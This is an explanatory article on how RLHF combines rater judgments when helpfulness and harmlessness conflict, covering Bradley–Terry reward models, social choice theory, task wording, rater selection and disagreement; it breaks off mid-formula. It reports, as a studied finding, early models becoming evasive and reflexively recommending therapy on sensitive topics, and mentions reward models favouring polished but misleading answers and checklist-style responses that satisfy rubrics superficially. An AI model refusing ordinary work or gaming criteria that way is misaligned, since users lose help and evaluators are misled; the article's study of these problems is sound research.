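# Combining rater preferences when an AI system's objectives conflict

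## How ratings train a model and how votes are combined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on people's judgments of its responses. A developer first trains the model to predict text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it a good assistant. The developer then pays raters (also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) to judge responses, and adjusts the model to produce more of what they favoured. Raters judge by one or more objectives, the qualities the developer wants in a response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

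An AI system's objectives can conflict. For example, the most helpful reply to a question about dangerous drug doses may also be the easiest to misuse. Raters can also disagree, even when they all apply the same objective, because people want different things from an assistant. Training uses one number per response, so the procedure that produces that number also resolves both kinds of conflict, whether or not anyone designed it to. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, provides terms for analyzing such procedures.

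Researchers first used this kind of human feedback on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to a broad range of customer requests. Their model, InstructGPT, brought RLHF to production scale, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 still presented feedback from humans and AI models as the main technique for this stage of training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025).

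### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters. The raters first wrote good answers to a set of prompts (the text that users send), and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting model for the later steps. Next, the raters ranked four to nine responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into comparisons. A comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt one rater thought better. Four responses give six comparisons, and nine give 36.

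Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to explain what makes an answer good. However, a comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was.

No developer can ask raters about every response that a model might ever produce. The comparisons therefore serve to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The usual recipe relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption about paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

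Pr(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of judgments go to the leader, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Fitting estimates the scores from the judgments by minimizing a loss, which for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the canonical way to build a reward model. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and the data contain no other response, the fitted lead is ln(73/27), or about 1. If 51 of 100 prefer A, the lead is ln(51/49), or 0.04. If all 100 prefer A, a larger lead always lowers the loss, so the fit needs a penalty on large scores to produce a finite lead.

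In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and reinforcement learning shifts probability toward responses with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity that developers maximise as

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π₀ is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different, so the second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what the raters judged, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that text. Without the penalty, the policy may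 also converge on a single high-scoring answer.

β controls how closely the trained model reflects the vote. The best policy under this formula multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and A has the 0.04 lead that comes from a 51–49 vote. With β at 1, the trained policy gives answer A 51% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1 it gives A 60% of the time, and with β at 0.01, 98%. Halpern and colleagues warn about magnifying small leads in this way. They write the penalty with 1/β, so a large β in their paper corresponds to a small one in the formula above.

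Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard alternative for open-weight models, rearranges that solution to express a response's score in terms of the policy. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula lets a developer train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so that assumption's effects on disagreement remain.

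### Two conflicts in one dataset

It treats disagreement as noise around one true set of scores. Any two of Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreements are slips or close calls, but others have causes that a developer would want to know about.

One cause is a conflict between objectives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains one set of comparisons based on helpfulness and another based on harmlessness. A developer who merges the two sets and fits one reward model loses the record of which question each rater was answering. Ouyang and colleagues faced the same conflict within a single project. They prioritized helpfulness during training but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a conscientious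 rater could have preferred one response in the first phase and the other in the second.

The other cause is conflict between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose developer asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college. Although everyone applied the same objective, helpfulness, and the chatbot improved on it by vote count, some users are worse off.

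Siththaranjan and colleagues treat both cases as examples of hidden context, which is anything that influenced a rating but is not an input to the reward model. Let z be the hidden context, which may be the rater's identity or the objective in use, and let u(A, z) be the value of A in that context. Leaving ties aside, the share of comparisons that A wins against B is the probability that u(A, z) is greater than u(B, z) when z is drawn at random. A pooled reward model is one that a developer fits to all the comparisons together without recording who made them or by which objective, so it can learn only from these shares.

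Suppose A wins exactly half of its comparisons with B. Every rater may find A more helpful and B safer, with half of the comparisons about helpfulness and half about safety. Alternatively, all the raters may have answered the same question, with half firmly preferring A and half firmly preferring B. Or the raters may have had no preference and effectively chosen at random. The pooled reward model gives A and B equal scores in all three cases, but the cases call for different action. If the objectives conflict, the developer can decide which takes priority for this kind of prompt without overruling any rater's judgment of helpfulness or safety. If the raters firmly disagree, any single answer disappoints half of them. If they are indifferent, the developer doesn't need to do anything.

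### Three answers to a medical question

Social choice theory starts from ballots. Take a borderline medical question: a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. There are three candidate responses. The full answer F states the dangerous dose and explains what it does to the body. The partial answer P gives the recommended daily limit and the warning signs of an overdose, and leaves out the dangerous dose. The refusal R declines and suggests a pharmacist. One hundred raters rank all three:

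- 51 raters rank F over P over R.
- 49 raters rank P over R over F.

The larger group wants the information, while the smaller group worries about misuse and would prefer no answer to a full one. The pairwise counts come from comparing the responses two at a time and noting which one each group ranks higher.

| Pair | The 51 prefer | The 49 prefer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| F against P | F | P | F wins 51–49 |
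| F against R | F | R | F wins 51–49 |
| P against R | P | P | P wins 100–0 |

A response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote is called the majority winner, or Condorcet winner. F is the majority winner here, although 49 of the 100 raters ranked it last. Some sets of ballots have no majority winner, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

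A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one item on a stated list better off and none worse off. If the list is the 100 raters, replacing R with P is a Pareto improvement because all of them prefer P. Switching between P and F is not a Pareto improvement in either direction, because 51 raters prefer F and 49 prefer P. F and P make up the Pareto front, the set of options from which no Pareto improvement is possible. The test therefore rules out R but doesn't determine whether to choose F or P.

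The result of the test depends on what is on the list. Suppose the list holds the two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of the raters. P is more helpful than R, but R is a refusal that discloses nothing, so a harmlessness score may well put R ahead. If it does, the move from R to P fails the test for objectives even though every rater wants it. Conversely, a rewritten answer can beat F on both average helpfulness and average harmlessness while some raters still prefer F.

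Majority voting picks F by two votes. Other well-regarded rules may pick a different response. One of them ranks responses by Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer a response to the other candidates. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules choose three different winners from the same ballots.

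### Arrow's theorem

It would be convenient if one rule were best on every count. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down some modest-looking requirements for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one, and proved that no rule meets them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for any combination of rankings, including combinations that nobody expects.
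- *Social ordering.* The result is a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- *Weak Pareto*, or unanimity. If every rater ranks P above R, so does the result.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no rater whose strict preferences always carry the day, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective order of F and P depends only on how the raters order F and P. Where they place R makes no difference.

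Simple majority voting satisfies all five conditions when there are two options, but no rule does when there are three or more. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) note in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that pairwise majority voting then fails only on social ordering. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that anyone who works from rankings and wants to avoid dictators and vetoes has to relax independence. Rules that award points for position relax it, because moving R up or down a ballot changes the points that go to F and P.

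Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every combination of rankings, but real disagreements often have more structure. The three medical answers can be ordered by how much they disclose, as R, P, F. Each rater has a favourite point on this line and likes answers less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when all rankings have this single-peaked shape and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always yields an ordering. The number of raters here is even, at 100, but their votes produce no ties, and the majorities rank F first, then P, then R. Arrow's theorem is therefore no obstacle in this case. Whether a margin of two votes should outweigh the fact that 49 people like the winner least is still a question of value.

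Arrow also allowed only rankings as input, but strength of preference can change which response wins. Suppose the raters score each response from 0 to 10. If the 51 give F 10, P 9 and R 0, and the 49 give P 10, R 8 and F 0, then P wins with 949 points to F's 510. If the 51 instead give F 10, P 1 and R 0, and the 49 give P 10, R 9 and F 8, then F wins with 902 points to P's 541, even though every rater ranks the responses in the same order as before.

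Adding up scores is a good rule that Arrow's theorem does not exclude, but it requires one rater's 10 to mean the same as another's. Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless those strengths are comparable between people. Verbal grades such as "good" and "poor" require less comparability between raters. Ranking responses by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions, though a closely related impossibility applies if raters have very different thresholds for awarding the grades.

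The same framework can be applied to conflicting objectives by treating helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a design of this kind, in which responses are rated separately on each principle and the ratings are then combined. Arrow's theorem probably does not apply to this design. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so there is no reason to demand a rule that works for every possible ranking. However, the problem of comparing strengths remains, because somebody has to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss of harmlessness.

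### How alignment differs from an election

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and in the textbook version every voter ranks all of them. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how preference data differs. The candidates are texts that a model generates, and their number is unlimited. Each rater sees a tiny sample, and few raters see any given response. The output is a scoring function that must also cover responses nobody has rated.

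Missing comparisons can change the outcome. Suppose the 100 raters had compared F with R (51–49 for F) and P with R (100–0 for P), but nobody had compared F with P. A Bradley–Terry fit would place F slightly above R and P far above both, so it would predict that almost everyone prefers P to F, although 51 of the 100 actually prefer F. The error comes from assuming that a single scale of scores underlies all the votes, not from a mistake by any rater.

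Halpern and colleagues say the scores have to generalize in three ways: from rated responses to unseen ones, from the developer's prompts to everyone's prompts, and from the hired raters to the wider population. Ouyang and colleagues ran a small test of generalization between people. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose comparisons were in the training data. The drop is slight, but every rater was recruited through the same process, so the result is little evidence of how well reward models generalize to the public. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

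An election also ends once the votes are in, but a language model's policy must still be trained using the reward model. Users interact only with the policy, and Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with good properties as a voting rule need not produce a policy that shares them. The result also depends heavily on the starting model. If the starting model produces answer P once in a thousand attempts, and P's reward is 2 higher than that of every alternative, the trained policy with β at 1 still gives P less than 1% of the time.

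## Wording the rating task when objectives conflict

In every comparison, raters answer a question that the developer wrote. The wording of that question is the developer's first chance to settle a conflict between objectives or leave it open. There are three common designs.

With an overall question, raters choose which response is better, all things considered. This design takes the least work because each pair needs only one answer, which can be used directly to train a reward model. Raters also weigh help against harm while reading the actual responses. But each rater decides how much weight to give each, and the comparison doesn't record those weights.

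A developer can ask raters separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. The developer can then see every pair on which the objectives conflict, and can change the weighting later without hiring raters again. This design needs more answers per pair, and raters have to judge one quality while ignoring another. The extra answers can matter because one response often has both good and bad qualities. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people to rate responses on five qualities. Participants also gave a toxic rating to 20.8% of the responses that they rated as emotionally aware.

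A developer can collect a separate dataset for each objective, with its own prompts and its own question for raters. The developer can use everyday requests for helpfulness and deliberate attacks for harmlessness, so that raters judge each objective on prompts where it matters. However, raters then never judge the same pair of responses on both objectives. Anthropic chose this design in 2022.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset

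Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had raters hold open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter language model. At each turn the rater saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In the helpfulness task, raters asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, raters tried to provoke harmful behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

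The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later batches came from better models and were almost entirely about helpfulness. The second had 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons, and the third had 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming ones. Nearly all the evidence about harm therefore came from the earliest and least trained model.

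Raters could also say how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so the training data contain no ties and don't distinguish a mild preference from a firm one. When researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspected this sample was worse than the rest of the data.

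The question about helpfulness also covered honesty. The researchers told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. In three examples from a separate test, the reward model confidently scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Researchers had written the worst of these examples by hand, so it may also have differed from anything in the training data.

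Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons at a time, varying the share from each task in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one objective did much worse than chance (50%) at predicting raters' choices on the other, which means they had learned to reward features that the other objective penalizes. This makes sense for red-teaming prompts, where doing more of what the user asked usually makes a response more harmful.

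Reward models trained on a mixture could do well on both objectives, especially the larger ones. The researchers suggest these models may first classify the request as ordinary or harmful, then score the response accordingly. Separate datasets make that shortcut easy to learn, because the type of prompt indicates which question the rater was answering. A borderline request, such as the earlier question about a dangerous dose of painkiller, fits neither type.

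### Why the model learned to refuse

Early in the project, many of the trained policies overreacted to anything remotely sensitive by recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to what the harmlessness data rewarded. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-teaming prompt. The policy only has to recognize a harmful request to produce it, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the data while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. More training on the same data couldn't teach it a better way to decline, because the data contained few examples of one.

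The wording of the task helps explain that gap. For a single pair, asking which response is more harmful collects the same information as asking which is less harmful. In a conversation, the two questions have different effects because the next turn builds on the response the rater picked. Raters who kept picking the more harmful response made the conversation progressively worse, and their later comparisons were between responses to those worse exchanges. The model could learn what not to do from this data, but after the first turn the data contained no examples of a good response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted responses that explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation".

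Asking raters to choose the least harmful response only partly solves the problem. In early trials, raters who were also trying to provoke harm found this confusing and made errors. Developers could avoid the confusion by having different people carry out the attacks and judge the responses. Bai and colleagues reduced the original problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and recommended that other developers let raters move conversations in the better direction.

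Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) add another cause in *Constitutional AI*, a follow-up by an overlapping team. They say that raters had rewarded evasiveness, as one would expect if harmlessness is the only criterion, since refusing to discuss a subject can hardly do harm. For new evaluations, they told raters to choose the more thoughtful and transparent of two equally harmless responses. In these evaluations, the measured gap in harmlessness between a helpfulness-only model and a model trained on both objectives was much smaller. The harmlessness score of the model trained on both even fell late in training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. The team had also changed its supplier of raters, so the new instruction may not explain the whole difference. The researchers present both causes as likely but untested, but a developer can guard against both by changing the instructions.

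### Asking about each objective separately

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared asking raters separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness with asking one overall question. In the main design, raters first marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violation. They then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, raters should rank a complete answer first for helpfulness and a refusal first for harmlessness. For the comparison, raters instead gave a single overall preference on responses from the first round of the project.

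Raters agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall question. These differences are modest, equivalent to majorities of about 81%, 79% and 74% if raters split in the same proportion on every pair of responses for a given question. Agreement between raters and researchers, which the team checked on a tenth of the data, fell from at least 90% with separate questions to below 80% with the overall one.

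High agreement may partly reflect how well the raters had learned the researchers' definitions. Dai and colleagues knew that raters could struggle with "artificially decoupled" objectives, so they wrote a guide to the difference between helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested about 200 candidates against their own answers, kept 70, and required 90% agreement before accepting a batch of work.

The result is still good evidence that a narrower question is easier to answer consistently, but it doesn't show that people agree on how an assistant should behave. In the painkiller example, all 100 raters might find the full answer F more helpful and the refusal R safer. Agreement on each separate question would then be 100%, but the raters could still split 51–49 on the overall question, and two raters picked at random would agree only about half the time. They would disagree about how much risk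 the extra help is worth, which neither separate question covers.

Asking raters about each objective separately leaves this trade-off to whoever combines the scores. That may be an improvement, since a developer with evidence about misuse can know more about the risks than a rater comparing two pieces of text, and can publish the weighting for others to criticize. But the developer then decides the weighting, and high agreement between raters doesn't justify that decision.

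A developer can also collect both kinds of answer. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) did this in *PKU-SafeRLHF* and trained three small language models each way. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each trained model beat its starting version.

| Starting model | Overall question: helpfulness | Overall question: harmlessness | Separate questions: helpfulness | Separate questions: harmlessness |
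|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3 | 88.6 | 87.4 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 92.5 |

Asking separate questions did better than asking for an overall preference in all six cases, although once by only 0.4 points. But the training method also differed. The researchers used ordinary RLHF for the overall preferences and Safe RLHF, which maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, for the separate answers, so the wording may explain only part of the difference. Collecting both kinds of answer is still useful, because a developer can check which weighting of the separate answers best predicts the raters' overall preferences.

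Under either wording, comparing two responses also doesn't show whether the less harmful one is still dangerous. Ji and colleagues therefore labelled individual responses with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The raters for *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which covers requests with both innocent and harmful uses, likewise scored each response for helpfulness and severity of harm.

### The responses that raters choose between

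Even a well-worded question reveals little about raters' preferences if the candidate responses are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that writes the candidates produces only secular replies, raters who want a religious one can only pick the secular reply they dislike least. The resulting comparisons look like evidence about style and don't record the minority's preference for a religious reply.

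Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking each to choose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had picked three of the four responses to express different values along two scales from international values research, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all their English responses leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. That range covered the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed.

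Taking several samples from a model didn't add much variety in values. On average, a set of four responses included a traditional one 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably make the values more varied. A single prompt asking for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

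They also tested whether the choice of candidate responses affects what a model can learn. They had an AI judge choose the response closer to a given value, using prompts from the PRISM dataset, and trained models on those choices. With independently sampled candidates, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat their starting versions only about half the time, close to chance. With deliberately varied candidates, they won about 70–90% of the time. The same AI judge chose the training labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied candidates make a preference learnable but doesn't show that real people would be happier with the outcome.

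The team then built a dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten raters judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. For 44% of the comparisons, raters explained their choice in writing.

The same reasoning applies to conflicts between objectives. A developer can't learn how much risk raters would accept for a more useful answer by having them compare two refusals. Comparing a full answer with a refusal shows which extreme a rater prefers. But only a set that includes the partial answer P can show that all 100 raters in the painkiller example would choose P over R. Ji and colleagues selected candidates with dissimilar wording, which is a sensible start, but two differently worded responses can still make the same trade-off.

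### Written criteria and AI graders

Researchers still use the 2022 data. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), for example, uses Anthropic's dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF. Other recent work replaces the bare question with a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response, and often has an AI model do the grading.

*Constitutional AI* describes an early version of AI grading. The researchers showed a language model a conversation, two responses and one principle, and asked which response fitted the principle better. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, specifically the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers used the model's probabilities for the two responses, such as 70–30, as a soft label, which is a training label that keeps the uncertainty instead of naming only a winner.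 This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.

With an AI grader, a developer can reword the task and relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone. When the trained models became preachy, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses, and behaviour seemed to improve. They also drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust. If the developer doesn't record which principle was used, it becomes part of the hidden context, because opposite labels may come from different principles.

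Rubrics divide the question further. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt and marks each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubric then supplies the training reward, so the trade-off between criteria is written down before training starts. *RubricHub* (2026) offers about 110,000 rubrics for such training. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes that these methods depend on the quality of the criteria.

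Fixed criteria can also become less useful as the model changes. In an *Autorubric* (2026) experiment, an AI grader applied an average of seven expert-written yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. One remedy, described in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), is to compare pairs of responses during training and add criteria for faults or merits that the original list missed. This method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone on several benchmarks.

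Most of these rubrics come from experts or AI models, but *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked the public. The project grew out of earlier work in which OpenAI gathered views from over 1,000 people and used some of those views to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *CoVal*, about 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt. They then rated six possible criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

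The criteria sometimes conflicted. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. OpenAI released a full version that includes conflicting criteria and a core version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

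Scores from either version matched an individual rater's choice between two new responses a little over 60% of the time, and the crowd's combined ordering of a pair about 75% of the time. The full version scores responses using each criterion's average rating. If half the participants rate a criterion 10 and the other half rate it −10, the average is zero and the criterion has no effect on the score, just as if nobody cared about it. A rubric can therefore hide a conflict between people as thoroughly as a single overall question does. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that training on such scores could encourage long, checklist-like responses that satisfy the criteria only superficially.

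The same risk arises when an AI model infers rubrics from existing comparisons. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a language model proposes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and later merges the collection into one. If the original raters disagreed about priorities, the merged rubric has to favour some raters' priorities over others', and readers may not be able to tell whose. AI graders can also have their own biases. The grader in *OpenSafeIntent* tended to give lower helpfulness scores than human raters did.

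### What to record with every rating

A developer who keeps only the winner of each pair can't repair most of these problems later. A usable record includes:

- the exact question and instructions, and any principle or rubric that the rater or AI grader saw;
- the source of the prompt, and whether its writer was trying to provoke harm;
- every candidate response, how the developer generated it, and which one continued the conversation;
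- a separate answer for each objective, including ties and strength of preference;
- a judgment of whether each response is acceptable on its own;
- an overall preference, for at least a sample of the same pairs;
- a pseudonymous code for the rater, or the name and version of the AI grader;
- the rater's reason in their own words, where the budget allows.

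## Choosing raters and interpreting their disagreement

Two developers can ask the same question about the same responses and get different datasets because they hired different raters. Jha (2026) observes in *Whose Gold?* that developers usually describe the hiring in an appendix and then treat raters as noisy instruments that all measure one underlying quality. That is reasonable if raters disagree because some were careless, but if they disagree because they want different things, the choice of raters partly decides what the model learns.

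### Four pools of raters

The cheapest pool is a convenience crowd, meaning whoever signs up on a crowdwork platform and passes the screening. Crowdworkers suit judgments that any attentive reader can make, such as which of two summaries is clearer, but the developer has little idea whom they represent. They may also use language models to do the work. Two of the ten researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), all of whom had worked on annotation projects, had trouble stopping this.

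Experts can check things that a crowd can't. In the painkiller example, a pharmacist knows whether the dose in the full answer is correct. But seven of the ten interviewees said that cost or time kept them from using experts regularly. Knowing pharmacology also doesn't give anyone special authority over how much risk of misuse the public should accept.

A representative sample, whose make-up matches the population's, is the natural choice for learning what the whole population thinks. But when only a few people rate each response, many responses will have no rater from a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population and three people rate each response, 86% of responses will have no rater from that group. A developer can recruit extra members of small groups, then give their ratings less weight when estimating the whole population's views.

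The fourth pool is the people most affected by the model's behaviour, such as low-income students in the earlier college-admissions chatbot example. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, recommend that members of communities targeted by hate speech help to label it. They warn that this work exposes people to repeated slurs and threats against themselves. They ask for proper pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support, and caution against treating a few raters as spokespeople for a community.

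A single project may need several pools of raters. Pharmacists could check the painkiller answers for accuracy, while a representative sample judges whether the extra information is worth the risk.

Jha measured how much the choice between crowdworkers and experts matters, using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. Jha examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and their labels differed on 23.6% when ties are counted. Both pools still ranked the six models in the same order.

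The rankings matched partly by luck. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and Jha estimates a 28% chance that such shifts would change the ranking of six models. The chance would be 86% with ten models and almost 100% with twenty. A stable ranking is also weak evidence about how the choice of pool affects training, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons, not average win rates. But Jha did not train reward models, and some of the differences between pools may cancel out in training too.

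The opposite winners could arise by chance even if experts and crowdworkers have the same standards. Suppose every rater in both pools picks the better response 80% of the time and otherwise errs at random. When two crowdworkers agree with each other and two experts agree with each other, the two groups would still pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. Random variation in MultiPref was evidently large, since the two experts disagreed on half of all pairs. To find out whether two pools have different standards, a developer needs enough raters in each to compare the disagreement between pools with the disagreement within them.

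Jha did find that all three AI judges matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who reports that an AI judge "agrees with humans" should therefore say which group of raters the judge was compared with.

Raters may also differ by country. PRISM is an unusually broad dataset, with ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Hidden Consensus* as evidence that preferences depend on the person and the context. But it averages only 20 people per country, and each conversation has a single participant, so Jha could not use it to compare two raters on the same item. Ratings might also differ between countries because people talked about different subjects. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same prompts everywhere, and the wide variation within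 each country makes nationality alone a poor guide to what a given rater wants.

### Four causes of disagreement and how to test for them

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe disagreement as noise when it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and as signal when the task calls on people's own beliefs and experiences. A developer should fix noise and keep signal, but the two look the same in a table of votes. Harvey and colleagues warn that managers often treat all low agreement as rater error, and sometimes refuse to pay large numbers of raters when the problem was the task itself. High agreement doesn't prove quality either, because raters can all misunderstand a question in the same way.

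In preference data, four causes are worth separating.

| Cause | In the painkiller example | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater overlooks a wrong dose | Repeat some pairs days later, and include pairs with an obvious answer | The rater fails the obvious pairs |
| Ambiguous prompt | Some raters picture a worried parent, others a person at risk | Add the missing detail and ask again | Most of the disagreement disappears |
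| Several acceptable answers | Two good partial answers differ only in layout | Allow "both acceptable" | Most raters accept both |
| Different values | Raters weigh access to information and misuse differently | Compare groups, and ask for reasons | Raters understand the answers alike, repeat their choices and still disagree |

Asking a rater the same question again is the most direct check for carelessness, but few researchers report doing it. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported such a test.

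*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of how consistently raters repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on personal information and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for answers they had first called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better. With so few people and pairs, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the opposite answer.

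Self-agreement matters because it limits how much agreement to expect between different people. Suppose a rater has a stable preference on every pair, and each rating matches it with probability q. The rater then repeats a choice with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

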